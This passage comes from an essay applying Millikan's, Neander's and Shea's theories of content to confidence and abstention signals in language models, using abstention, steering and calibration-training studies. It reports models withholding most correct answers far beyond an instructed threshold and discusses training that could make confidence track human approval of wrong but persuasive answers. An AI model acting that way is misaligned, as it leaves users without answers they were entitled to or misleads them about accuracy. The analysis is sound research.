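If the circuit has two stages, the two theories therefore locate the mistake in different places, although Millikan could also accept that a signal with two consumers has two contents. Existing experiments don't establish how separate the stages are. Ferrando and colleagues left out names for which the model got just one fact right, and their labels don't distinguish a name the model has often encountered from one about which it can answer a particular question. An experiment could test this by asking the model two questions about the same person, one that it can answer and one that it can't. A feature that is equally active for both is more likely to track familiarity than the ability to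 answer, whatever researchers have labeled it.

### Neander's theory

Karen Neander agrees with Millikan that content depends on functions, but she looks at the mechanism that produces a signal instead of the one that uses it. A system responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes it to do something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her account says that a sensory or perceptual state R represents that C is present if two conditions hold:

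- Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something closer in the causal chain, such as light reflected from C, this was because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition explains why we see chairs and not the light that comes from them. The first distinguishes Neander's theory from Millikan's, and is why the kimu represent red on Neander's theory. For Millikan, the frog's signal means "frog food". For Neander, it means "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to how nutritious things are, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had.

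Applied to language models, Neander's theory favours the view that the signal represents familiarity. Processing Karpathy's name can activate the signal, but the availability of a suitable paper can't if the model hasn't yet tried to retrieve one. Training may have kept the signal because familiar names usually lead to right answers, just as evolution kept the frog's response because small, dark things were usually food. Neither benefit is part of the content on this theory, so the signal was accurate and the error was in how the refusal mechanism used it.

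The theory still allows for error. A frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark enough to be what its signal represents. Similarly, the name signal would misrepresent if an invented name activated it merely by sharing a surname with someone famous.

Neander's main argument is that scientists need these contents. Standard theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's surface features first and its deeper properties later. Neander and Schulte object that, in simple cases, Millikan's theory lets the brain represent only the deeper properties, so it can't describe the earlier steps. An engineer tracing the refusal circuit also needs to describe the earlier steps. If she describes the name signal only as "I can answer this", she leaves out the step from a familiar name to an answerable question, which is where the error occurred in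 the Karpathy case.

### Replies to Neander and Millikan

One objection to Neander is that perception can represent things that don't cause it. Ganson argues that people see distance partly by using cues that are statistically related to distance but not caused by it. If so, a name signal could represent that the model has an answer, because familiarity is a statistical cue that it has one. Millikan gives the example of a thought about tomorrow, which tomorrow can't have caused. Her example doesn't refute Neander, who limits her theory to sensory and perceptual states, but it is unclear whether a feature in the middle of a language model counts as either.

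Familiarity raises a further difficulty for Neander, because it isn't in the prompt either. The name "Karpathy" activates the signal. The network reacts to this name because the name appeared often in training, but that is a fact about the past. Her theory might therefore give the signal a long disjunctive content, such as "Jordan, or Karpathy, or Paris, and so on". Her best reply is probably that the network responds to a match between the name and something stored in its weights. That is close to familiarity, although a name could match by luck without ever having appeared in training.

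Millikan has a further reply to the worry that her theory makes content too specific, so that the frog's signal would mean "uninfected food". The signal could mean this only if the frog's visual system responded to something that carried information about infection, and it doesn't.

This reply creates a problem for "I can answer this", because a known name with an unknown fact is like an infected fly. If the mechanism that produces the signal receives only the name, it isn't sensitive to anything that distinguishes the facts the model has about Karpathy from those it lacks. By Millikan's reasoning, the content might then be only "I have facts about this person", which was true of Karpathy. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a feature computed at the name can depend on the question only if the question comes first. A feature computed at the end of the prompt can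 depend on both the name and the question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this reply departs from Millikan's original theory. Under the original theory, the Karpathy signal was false. With the reply added, only a signal sensitive to the whole question could be false in this way. This brings Millikan's theory closer to Shea's division between an early signal and a later one.

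This division is also the most useful for repairing the model. Retraining the early signal to be low for Karpathy whenever the question is obscure could make it harder for the model to retrieve facts it does have. It would be safer to leave that signal alone and train the later one on questions that combine familiar names with obscure facts.

The problem would remain if a different consumer used the signal. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) proposes using a probe for known names to control how specific an answer is, so that the model gives details only about things it encountered in training and is more general about everything else. This avoids many refusals. But because Karpathy's name is familiar, the model could still give a specific title for a paper he never wrote.

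### Confidence in the wrong question

Some signals stay high even when the input is damaged and the answer is wrong. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with every word of the answer hidden and fill in the words over several steps. At each step, the model fills the positions where its most likely word has the highest probability. The paper measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities its words had when the model filled them in.

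They gave a model called LLaDA 400 school mathematics problems, first in clean form and then with some neighbouring letters swapped.

| Measure | Clean problems | Damaged problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| AUROC for correct answers | 0.666 | 0.575 |

A probe inside the network separated clean from damaged problems with an AUROC of at least 0.996. But when Yadav and colleagues used the probe to predict which damaged problems LLaDA would get right, its AUROC was only 0.533. Its predictions were still well calibrated, with an error of 0.012, as predictions can be even when they give every problem about the same chance of success.

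A signal about the question can help, because a gate also has to choose between questions, and some are harder than others. A probe that read only the model's activations for the question reached an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.720 when it also read those for the answer. They argue that no such signal can help, since it is the same for every possible answer to a question, but this is too strong. However, knowing that a question is damaged helps very little when every question is damaged.

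Yadav and colleagues suggest that confidence is high because the model silently repairs the question and then solves the repaired version. Suppose a damaged word could have been "fifteen" or "fifty". If the model settles on "fifty" and solves that problem consistently, its confidence will be high even if the person meant "fifteen". On this account, confidence tracks how well the solution fits together, not the quality of the input or the correctness of the answer.

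The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because LLaDA was almost as confident on clean problems, 44% of which it got wrong. Confidence can also stay high when repair seems unlikely. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, darkened photographs of food until a model's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 99% to 22%, about the level of guessing. The average probability of the words in its answers fell by only 0.057. Silent repair could be tested directly by checking whether LLaDA's wrong answers are correct answers to plausible repaired versions of the questions.

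In LLaDA, the probability of each word has a consumer, the procedure that decides which position to fill next. This procedure works when the words it fills early fit the rest of the answer. On both Millikan's and Shea's theories, a high probability therefore plausibly means that the word is safe to fill in now. This can be true of every word in a flawless solution to a different problem from the one posed.

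The average over the whole answer has no such consumer. An engineer could connect it to a gate that releases correct answers, but the average was above 0.95 for 99.2% of LLaDA's wrong answers to damaged problems. A gate set at 0.95 would release nearly all of these, and because the average has an AUROC of 0.575, no other setting would do much better than releasing everything. On either theory, the average would have to get the content "this answer is correct" from the gate's success, and the gate would have very little.

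## Language models deciding whether to give an answer

LLaDA's average confidence would have no use until an engineer added a gate, but some language models can act as their own gate by declining to answer when the prompt allows it. In 2026 Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind published three studies of what guides that choice, two of them with colleagues. Using a method borrowed from experiments on animals, the researchers measured the confidence of finished models and compared it with what the models did next. They did not train a confidence signal in any of the studies.

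### Rats that wait for a reward

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) takes as its model experiments in which a rat smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right depending on which odour dominates. The reward comes after an unpredictable delay, and the rat can either wait for it or leave and start a new trial. Waiting uses up time, so it is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right, and rats do wait longer after choices they are more confident in. Armin Lak and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to time this waiting well.

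On both Millikan's and Shea's theories, the state that controls the rat's waiting is about correctness, because waiting brings a reward only after a correct choice. The rat must also decide how long to wait, so different values of the state are useful, as they were for the gate whose penalty varied. This favours the view that the content is a probability. The rat also has a suitable history, because it learned to wait by getting rewards.

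Neuroscientists define this probability in a theory called statistical decision confidence. The evidence from the mixture, Δ, is positive if it favours "right" and negative if it favours "left". Noise in the brain adds a random error ε, so the animal has access only to *d* = Δ + ε. It goes right if *d* is positive and left if negative. Its confidence is P(correct | *d*), the probability that its choice is correct given *d*, which rises as *d* gets further from zero.

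Suppose Δ is equally likely to be −2, −0.5, 0.5 or 2, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average distance of *d* from zero is then as follows.

| Choice | Hard mixture (0.5 from zero) | Easy mixture (2 from zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.01 | 2.06 |
| Wrong | 0.64 | 0.37 |

A distance of 2.06 gives a 97% chance of being correct, and a distance of 0.37 gives 63%. As the mixtures get easier, confidence rises after correct choices but falls after wrong ones. An error on an easy mixture happens only when the noise is large enough to push *d* past zero, and the noise seldom pushes it much further. On a graph, the lines for correct and wrong choices start together and spread apart, a pattern called the folded X.

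### Answer logits in visual decisions

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked for this pattern in four models that can process images. A language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If there are two possible answers and their logits differ by 2, the preferred answer has a probability of 88%. The researchers treated the logit difference as a possible counterpart of *d*.

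The models compared the contrast of two patches, compared the sizes of two circles, or judged whether a shape was angular or round. A model without randomness gives the same logits whenever it receives the same image. To get the variation that noise provides in a rat, the researchers made many images at each level of difficulty and changed irrelevant details such as an object's exact position. They then tested for four signatures:

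- The more an image favours an answer, the more often the model gives it.
- The logit difference, counted as positive for one answer and negative for the other, rises steadily with the evidence.
- Among images of equal difficulty, a larger logit difference goes with a higher chance of being correct.
- The size of the logit difference shows the folded X.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures on each task. For contrast, its logit difference rose with the evidence after correct choices (slope +8.08) and fell after wrong ones (slope −1.11). The model also showed the signatures when judging which of two cities had more people, although it was right only 62% of the time.

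The folded X did not appear in every test. When Gemma 3 12B made errors about contrast, its logit difference stayed flat instead of falling. The pattern was also absent for CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes in which Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 judged whether an object was present or whether two groups were equally numerous. The researchers blurred the scenes by different amounts. At a given level of blur, correct answers still tended to have larger logit differences. But when the models made errors, the difference stayed roughly flat as the images became clearer, and for Qwen's counting it rose. Kumaran and colleagues reply that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what pattern the theory predicts. That is reasonable, but it means researchers can test the theory only on tasks simple enough to specify the evidence in advance.

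Even given the full set of signatures, the logit difference could represent either the probability of being correct or just the strength of the evidence. Suppose Δ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* is 1. The choice is 88% likely to be correct if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only 62% if it has a standard deviation of 2. A signal for the probability should therefore fall when the noise increases, while a signal for the strength of the evidence can stay the same. The experiments never varied the noise separately from the evidence, so their results fit either interpretation.

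The researchers also told Qwen to withhold its answer about contrast unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 99.95% of the answers it released were correct. The logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the actual difference in contrast. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal, because Qwen mostly withheld the answers with the smallest logit differences. Qwen ranked its answers well, but it set the threshold much too high, since 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct, far more than the 60% in the instruction. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, releasing every answer would have scored 7,660 points per 10,000 trials, while Qwen's choices would have scored about 1,230.

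### Does confidence cause abstention?

A signal can predict abstention without causing it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for causation in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 70B, which abstained only 4% of the time.

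In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured confidence from the models' answer probabilities, rescaled to fit accuracy on 1,000 other questions, and separately asked each model to rate its answer. In Phase 2 they repeated the questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one.

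GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6%, and 69.1% of the answers it gave were correct. An increase of 0.1 in its Phase 1 confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text. Fitting a curve to these choices gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. Kumaran and colleagues report thresholds of 77% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemma. The GPT-4o figure is doubtful, because their coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone give 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%.

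In Phase 3, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and measured how far the probability of its best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with a large gap and for 25 with a small gap, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. On 500 other questions, they added or subtracted this direction in the middle layers. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

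They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Changes in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect on abstention, and changes in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision accounted for another 26.2%.

The 67.1% is less informative than it looks, because the "intermediate step" is almost the decision itself. Gemma always gives the option with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when abstaining has a higher probability than all four answers. The measure of changed confidence was the change in the best answer's lead over abstaining. Before steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a lead of 0.12. If steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.33, the lead falls by 0.15 and Gemma abstains, as it must whenever a lead of 0.12 falls by more than 0.12.

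The steering direction has the same weakness, because the researchers built it from large and small leads over abstaining. A direction that meant only "decline" could have had the same effect. When steering made Gemma answer only 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%. That 5.5-point difference doesn't favour a closer link between the direction and correctness either. The experiment shows that some internal state controls abstention, but not that this state represents the answer as correct.

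In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold *T*, which ranged from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was roughly *T* = 1.80*C* − 97.6, where *C* is its Phase 1 confidence in per cent. When its confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46. When its confidence was below about 54%, it usually abstained even at a threshold of 0. DeepSeek gave its confidence and the threshold about equal weight (its coefficient for *C* was 1.05, compared with GPT-4o's 1.80), and Gemma gave its confidence less weight than the threshold (0.66).

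As with the bird classifier's variable-penalty gate, this makes it more plausible that the signal describes something and isn't only a command to decline. It isn't conclusive, because a general inclination to decline, added to pressure from the instruction, would fit the same curve.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for answer-probability confidence, but it was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In June 2026 Kumaran followed up with a simpler experiment. A model answered a question and then rated how likely its answer was to be correct, using either ten labels from "no chance" to "almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentioned abstention. The model later received the question and its answer without the rating, and chose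 either to abstain or to commit to the answer, which would then go to a user.

For each signal, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting abstention. A positive gap means the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The questions came from the same factual collection as before and from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question.

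| Questions | Model | Labelled rating | Numerical rating | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Factual | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Factual | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Factual | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
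| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Gemma 4's labelled ratings of its factual answers had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention but only 0.53 for correctness. The gap, meaning the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness, was positive for labelled ratings in all eight rows. For answer probability, it was 0.02 or less in six of them. Kumaran also tested four models that reason at length before answering, on up to four question sets of varying difficulty. The gap for labelled ratings was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. It also persisted for the first four models when the abstention prompt no longer urged caution.

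A signal that is purely about correctness can produce such a gap. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 0.9 for 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and at 0.6 for another 100, 60 of them correct. These ratings are perfectly calibrated. If the model withholds every answer rated 0.6 and gives the rest, the ratings predict abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, a gap of 0.30, which is larger than any in the table.

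### Two accounts of the gap

Kumaran recognises this problem and sets out two accounts of the ratings. In the first, a rating is a noisy estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the answer, and the model abstains when the rating is too low. In the second, the rating also includes an inclination to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

To test whether the ratings are noisy estimates or contain an inclination to commit, Kumaran used answer probability as a stand-in for the evidence. He fitted a straight line to predict each rating from the answer probability, then subtracted the prediction from the rating to get a residual. Kumaran reasoned that the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness if it is only noise, but should predict abstention alone if the ratings contain an inclination to commit. For labelled ratings, the residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention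 and 0.49 for correctness, which Kumaran takes as support for an inclination to commit.

But a noisy estimate could give the same result if the model compares the noisy rating with a threshold, because the noise then affects the decision too. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.5 for every answer, but noise raises half of the ratings to 0.7 and lowers the rest to 0.3. If the model withholds every answer rated below 0.6, the residuals of +0.2 and −0.2 predict abstention perfectly but don't predict correctness. Kumaran's prediction for noisy estimates holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. The analysis does show that ratings and decisions share something beyond answer probability, which could be an inclination to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model acts on.

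In several cases, answers with lower residuals were more often correct, and Kumaran treats this reversal as further evidence against noisy estimates. But the subtraction used to compute the residual can itself cause the reversal. Nearly 99% of Gemma 4's valid numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100. Among identical ratings, the residual is lowest where answer probability is highest, and those answers are the most likely to be correct. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to one minus answer probability's own AUROC of 0.79. The labelled ratings must also contain many ties, since there are only ten labels. The same effect would lower the residual's AUROC for abstention, so the residual may be more strongly related to the decision to abstain than its AUROC of 0.64 suggests.

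### Inside Gemma

Kumaran then examined Gemma 4's activations just after its answer appeared, before any prompt had mentioned abstention. A probe trained to predict whether the model would later answer or abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the probes reached 0.68 and 0.53. Gemma 3 gave similar results after the answer (0.95 and 0.64). The probes for the decision and for correctness used almost unrelated directions in the activations.

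As expected, the decision is easier to predict than correctness, because it depends only on the model and its input, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may lack. The timing is more informative. Much of what later determines the decision appears only once the activations reflect a particular answer, so it can't just be a reaction to the subject of the question, the way familiarity with a name might be.

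For the steering test, Kumaran compared activations for high and low ratings to find a direction for stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with the direction for answer probability. Adding the remainder during the decision made Gemma 4 abstain more often when it pushed toward low confidence, and slightly less often when it pushed toward high confidence. The second effect may have been small because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The part specific to answer probability also affected abstention. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

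This experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment because the direction came from ratings that Gemma gave when it couldn't abstain. It is good evidence that Gemma's ratings and its decisions about whether to answer draw on a common state. It doesn't show what that state represents, because a state that meant "this is correct" and a state that meant "commit to this" should both raise ratings and reduce abstention.

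### "This is correct" or "I will stand by this"

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a readout of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. To ask whether that readiness is also the content of stated confidence, we need to distinguish the words from the internal state behind them.

The model never received its own rating when it made the later decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim that the rating caused the decision. The rating's consumers are the people and programs that read it. On Millikan's theory, words get their functions from past use, and people have kept saying "almost certain" because the phrase helps listeners when what it describes is very likely to be true. The prompt also asked how likely the answer was to be correct, so to a reader "almost certain" means that the answer is very probably correct. The ratings were often inaccurate. On the factual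 questions, the labelled ratings differed from actual accuracy by 24 to 35 percentage points on average.

The closer correlation with commitment doesn't change this, just as a fuel gauge doesn't represent the current in its wire.

If the internal state means "I will stand by this", that could be an instruction or a forecast. As an instruction, it is compatible with "this is correct", just as the hen's call both signals food and summons the chicks. As a forecast, it would need a consumer that benefits from information about what the model will do. For example, a help desk might install a program that reads the state and alerts a human expert whenever the model is going to decline to answer. For that program, the state would be accurate if the model did decline, even if the withheld answer was right.

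Kumaran's experiments give no sign of a consumer inside the models that would benefit from a forecast of the model's decision. The mechanism that makes the decision doesn't benefit from one. If the state controls the decision, the forecast comes true whether the model gives a correct answer or a wrong one, so its truth can't explain why some answers succeed and others fail. The June results give little reason to interpret the state's content as a forecast rather than as "this is correct". They fit a state that both directs the model to commit to an answer and represents that answer as correct, often falsely.

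### Use without a known history

The steering experiments show that the state has a use now, but both theories also require that a history or a design made that use matter.

The experiments don't supply a standard of success. In Kumaran's June experiment, GPT-4o was right on about 1,274 of 2,000 factual questions. It withheld 65.1% of its correct answers and 84.6% of its wrong ones, so it gave about 445 correct answers and 112 wrong ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a withheld answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, GPT-4o scores 221, compared with −178 if it had given every answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, it scores 333, compared with 548. So whether GPT-4o gained anything by abstaining depends on a penalty that the experiment didn't include.

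The researchers designed the prompts, and on Shea's theory a prompt that tells a model to withhold doubtful answers could give the model and prompt together a task function. But they chose some prompts for a different reason. In Phase 4 of the earlier study, GPT-4o's prompt made Gemma abstain too rarely, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. In the contrast task, they picked the 60% threshold because it made Qwen both commit and abstain often enough to analyse. They based both choices on how often the model abstained, not on whether it withheld the wrong answers.

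The models' own training is a more likely source, and some indirect evidence supports this. In Gemma 2, chat training seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal for unfamiliar names. But no comparable experiment has traced the state that appears after an answer. The four-phase study does not establish whether the models' different thresholds came from training, and Kumaran only suggests that current training may reward caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness.

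The state's content would depend on how developers score the model's choices in training. Suppose they train it on 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. If they use an answer key, committing to an answer succeeds only when it is correct, so the state comes to mean "this is correct". Suppose instead that human raters give 1 point for each released answer they approve of and subtract 2 for each one they don't. They approve of all 600 correct answers, but also of 250 wrong ones that sound right. Committing to every approved answer earns 850 points, while committing only to the correct ones earns 600. On both theories, the state would then come to mean "people will accept this answer", and it would be accurate even for the 250 wrong answers.

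A state with this second history could also predict commitment much better than correctness, so the June results don't rule this history out. To tell the two histories apart, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with each kind of reward, and test the state on answers that are wrong but persuasive. For existing models, they could run the June experiment on versions saved at different stages of training. If the link between the state and abstention grew stronger at some stage, they could check whether the rewards at that stage depended on correct answers or on approval.

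## Stated confidence trained toward correctness or toward the model's own uncertainty

Developers can also train a language model's stated confidence. They can reward the model when its stated confidence matches whether the answer was correct, or when it matches the model's own uncertainty, which they estimate from how often its sampled answers agree. A reader can't tell from the number the model states which method the developers used.

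### Rewarding a match with correctness

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

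*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the best report is *q* = *p*, as it was for the probe trained with squared error. The average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Some other penalties would not always favor that answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the model could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

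Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection that requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table gives the results for new HotpotQA questions and for six other collections. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

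| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below 0.37, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

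The best possible policy provably loses no accuracy, but training may not find it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. On problems from a 2024 competition, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% after training on correctness alone. The paper's own method rewards the words of the answer and the confidence number separately. The target for the number combines whether this answer was correct with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the question. Over five mathematics tests, this method had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the method of Damani and colleagues.

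Ma and colleagues penalise the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the target, rather than the squared gap, and this choice can reward overconfidence. Suppose the two parts of the blend count equally and six of the eight attempts are correct. The target is then 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which kind of attempt it has made, it minimises its expected penalty by reporting 0.875, although its chance of being correct is 0.75. With a squared penalty, the best report would be 0.75.

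Two later papers still train confidence toward correctness but change the confidence report. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

### Rewarding a match with the model's own uncertainty

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, wanted stated confidence to match what they call intrinsic confidence. To measure intrinsic confidence, they sample more responses to the same question, and a second model checks each sentence of the original response against them. Each sampled response scores 1 if it is consistent with the sentence, 0 if it isn't, and 0.5 if the check doesn't apply. The average score, *g*, is the intrinsic confidence in that sentence,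 and calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

If *c* is the confidence the model states for a sentence, the main reward is 1 − (*c* − *g*)², with a weight of 12. The rewards for matching stated confidence to correctness and for correctness itself each have a weight of only 1. The remaining rewards are for using the right format.

In an extra step called "metacognitive feedback", the model rates from 0 to 1 how well the stated confidence in each response matches its internal confidence. A program compares this rating with the share of sentences for which *c* was within 0.1 of *g*. If the response earned an above-average main reward, an accurate rating multiplies how strongly that reward reinforces it, by up to 2. For example, if the model gives a rating of 0.8 and *c* was within 0.1 of *g* for every sentence, the multiplier is 1 + (1 − 0.2²) = 1.96.

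Liu and colleagues trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten collections of questions on subjects including science, mathematics and trivia. Each model's score was 1 minus the average gap between *c* and *g*, with equal weight given to every part of the model's range of intrinsic confidence.

| Model | Before training | Same rewards, no ratings | With ratings |
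|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. If *g* ranges from 0 to 1, a model that always states 0.5 has an average gap of 0.25 on one-sentence answers and so scores 0.75, well above the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues treat as the score for a report unrelated to intrinsic confidence. Both models started well below 0.75 and finished somewhat above it. They weren't just repeating one number, though, since on the collection used for training their reports matched intrinsic confidence similarly well at every level.

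Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples from all ten test collections, with the intrinsic confidence filled in. Without this step, Qwen3 8B averaged only 0.69.

The two methods are hard to compare directly because neither set of results shows how a method performs by the other's standard. Liu and colleagues report how well intrinsic confidence predicts correctness, but not how well the trained stated confidence does. Damani and colleagues don't compare stated confidence with agreement among samples in their main experiments.

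### Nine wrong answers out of ten

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.9 for Sydney and 0.1 for Canberra, but only Canberra is correct. The table shows the model's reward for stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1. For Liu and colleagues, it includes only the two rewards that depend on the stated confidence.

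| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward of Damani and colleagues | Reward of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.9 | −0.81 | 12.19 |
| Sydney | 0.1 | −0.01 | 5.31 |
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.99 | 5.31 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 0.19 | 12.19 |

The two rewards favour opposite reports for both answers. The blend used by Ma and colleagues is closer to the correctness reward here. It also uses several attempts, but it counts how many were correct rather than how many agreed. If its two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.05 for Sydney and 0.55 for Canberra.

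A model can learn to report low confidence in Sydney only if something in its activations distinguishes this question from others that it answers just as consistently. Suppose nothing does, and 80% of such answers are correct. The best report is then 0.8 under the reward of Damani and colleagues, and (12 × 0.9 + 0.8)/13, or about 0.89, under that of Liu and colleagues. The two models would therefore report similar confidence, even though a report of 0.9 for Sydney would be far too high as a measure of correctness, since Sydney is wrong, and exactly right as a measure of the model's own uncertainty.

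### What prompts change

Asking a model to report its internal uncertainty would take less work than training it to. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 models. On the eight tasks with fixed answer options, they measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option. On the other two, they measured how much five sampled answers differed in meaning.

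On the tasks with fixed options, models and prompts with higher average stated confidence also tended to have higher average internal confidence (a correlation of 0.48). But across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. A gate is applied to individual questions, so the second correlation is the relevant one. Stated confidence was further from actual accuracy in instruction-tuned models than in their base models (a calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191).

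Zhang and colleagues then put short remarks before the questions for three of the models. Some praised the model, some criticised it, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Remark | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |
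| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link with internal confidence. The instruction to report internal probabilities did not significantly change either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tone changes how confident a model sounds without grounding that confidence in its probabilities. But they don't report the probabilities for these prompts, so the remarks may have changed those too.

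Asking for a confidence rating didn't change accuracy in any of the models. It also didn't change the internal probabilities in the instruction-trained models, though it shifted them slightly in the others. An instruction can therefore specify what a model's confidence rating should mean without connecting the rating to any state that would make it accurate. Training toward correctness and training toward the model's own uncertainty are both meant to build that connection.

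### The program that computes the reward

During training, the program that computes the reward is the first to use the stated number. If that program counts as a consumer, changing the target might seem to change the content immediately, since one program needs the number to match correctness and the other needs it to match agreement.

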